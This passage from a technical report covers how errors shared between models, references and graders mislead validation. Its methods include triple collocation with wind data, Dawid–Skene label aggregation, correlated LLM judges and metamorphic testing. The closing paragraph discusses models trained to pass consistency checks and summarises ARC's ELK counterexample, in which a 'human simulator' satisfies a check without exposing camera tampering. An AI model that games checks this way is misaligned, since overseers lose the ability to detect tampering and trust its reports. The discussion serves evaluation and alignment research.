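| Training reference | 1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
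| Independent source | 1 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |

The method estimates a larger error for the independent source than for the other two, although all three are equally accurate. This mistake is undetectable from the data, because the three mean squared differences (0.8, 2 and 2) are the same as they would be if the errors were uncorrelated and the estimates were right.

The wind speeds from northern Norway show the same problem with real data. From the differences reported earlier, triple collocation would estimate an error of 1.14 m/s for GraphCast, 2.71 m/s for the stations and practically zero for ERA5. ERA5 certainly has errors, but GraphCast was trained on it and both describe averages over large grid cells, which can make their errors correlated. The grid cells alone could have this effect, since *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) warns that sources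 covering different areas or volumes are likely to have correlated errors.

#### Measuring the shared error with a fourth source

A fourth source makes it possible to measure how much error the model shares with its reference. Suppose two sources are independent of each other and of both the model and the reference, and each has an error variance of 1. Applying triple collocation to the model and these two sources gives the model's true error variance, 1. Doing the same for the reference also gives 1. The mean squared difference between model and reference is 0.8, so

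shared error (covariance) = (1 + 1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.6

A control model that never trained on the reference shows how much of this would have arisen anyway.

The result still depends on knowing which sources are independent. The same differences among the four would occur if the model and reference had independent errors with a variance of 0.4, and the other two sources had variances of 1.6 and shared an error with a covariance of 0.6. Comparing four sources can show that some pair shares an error, but not which pair, because, as Li and Cai describe, disagreements show only how errors differ and not any error common to all sources.

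Researchers therefore have to argue from how each source was made. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares winds from a new satellite method with existing satellite winds and weather balloons. It leaves out ERA5 because ERA5 uses both the existing satellite winds and the balloons. The two satellite products may still share errors, but this would change both error estimates by the same amount, so their ranking would stay the same.

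The study also sets negative variance estimates to zero, attributing them to small samples. An error shared with the reference can also make the estimate negative. If the model's error variance were 0.5 and its error covariance with the reference 0.6, the estimate would be −0.1 however large the sample, so a persistent negative value is a useful warning of shared error.

#### The same idea for labels

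Labels can't be subtracted like temperatures, but agreement between graders provides similar information. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts from a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each grader's error rates against that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the method assumes graders err independently once the true label is fixed.

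With three graders that accept or reject answers, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of answers that are correct. The verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate the unknowns, but not enough to also test the assumption that the graders' errors are independent.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough to estimate both graders' error rates, if they grade two groups of items with different shares of correct answers. Each group provides three independent numbers, and the six together are enough to estimate the four error rates and the two shares. But each grader's error rates must be the same in both groups, and for AI judges they often are not.

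Shared errors mislead these methods in the same way. Suppose a model, its training reference and an independent grader each label 80% of items correctly. The model and reference share most of their mistakes and agree 90% of the time, while each agrees with the independent grader 68% of the time. If each grader errs equally often on both labels, independence would imply that

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

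Solving this for the three pairs puts the model and the reference at about 95% and the independent grader at 70%.

Independence is especially doubtful for language models, as seen with the panels of judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to their shared training text, similar designs and reused prompts.

Estimating errors from several sources avoids the need for an audit, but finding an independent source can be as hard as doing one. For language tasks, that source will often have to be people who did not write the reference or see the model's answers.

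### Relations that must hold whatever the answer

Software testers often don't know what a program should output for a given input. They call this the *oracle problem*, and *Gimitest* (2026) cites a 1982 paper by Weyuker as an early source. *Metamorphic testing* avoids the problem by changing the input and checking how the output changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits the idea to Chen, Cheung and Yiu in 1998, and notes that a single relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs. For example, replacing a word in a film review with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies the review as positive.

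Physical laws provide many such relations, but only some can reveal a learned error. For example, the upwind solver for the advection equation moves a spike of height 1 by half a cell per step and blurs it. The table shows four relations that the exact solution satisfies.

| Relation | Exact solution | Upwind solver |
|---|---|---|
| The total over all cells stays at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving the starting spike by one cell moves the result by one cell | Yes | Yes |
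| After four steps, the sum of the squared values is still 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Four steps with the wind and four against it restore the height of 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

A network that copied the solver perfectly would pass the first two checks, however inaccurate the solver was, and fail the last two. To detect a learned error, developers need a relation that the true solution satisfies and the reference violates.

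Failing such a check doesn't prove that the model copied the reference, because a poorly trained network would also fail. The size of the violation helps distinguish the two cases. If the network's sum of squares is also 0.27, and the network matches the solver on other starting patterns, copying is the likely explanation. The check is also worth running on the reference itself, which is how researchers found that the forces in some quantum datasets don't add up to zero.

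A relation can be wrong, or valid only under some conditions. For example, mirroring the flow around a cylinder should mirror the result only if the channel and the incoming flow are mirrored too. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes checking that each relation is physically valid before using it. It also separates real failures from cases where the relation doesn't apply and from small numerical differences.

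#### Consistent but wrong

For language models, useful changes include rephrasing a question and reordering its options. Philippov and colleagues shuffled the list of senses, which normally starts with the most common one. The accuracy of a system that always chose the first sense would have fallen from 61.6% to 25.2%. The accuracy of five leading models changed by only 0.23 points on average, and they still chose the same sense on about 96% of the items. Their scores therefore do not depend much on the order of the senses.

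A model can choose the same wrong sense every time, and shuffling the options would not expose the mistake. For example, one sentence in the study mentions a "negotiation text". Three leading models and the old key all took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the sense that means the activity of negotiating.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how often metamorphic checks miss errors by comparing them with labelled answers. Each check tested whether the model's answers to an original input and an altered version had the expected relation. In about 27% of these pairs, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, so the check missed the error. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, probably because the model got the altered version wrong. Comparing only the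 original answers with their labels would have missed these faults.

Rewarding models in training for passing these checks can defeat the checks' purpose. The checks are convenient to train on because they need no true labels and little compute. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to discourage human simulators by rewarding answers that respond to changes in the first model's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that uses this state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the scenes that fit the video. Its answers vary with the internal state, as the proposal requires, but they are no better at revealing whether someone has tampered with the cameras.
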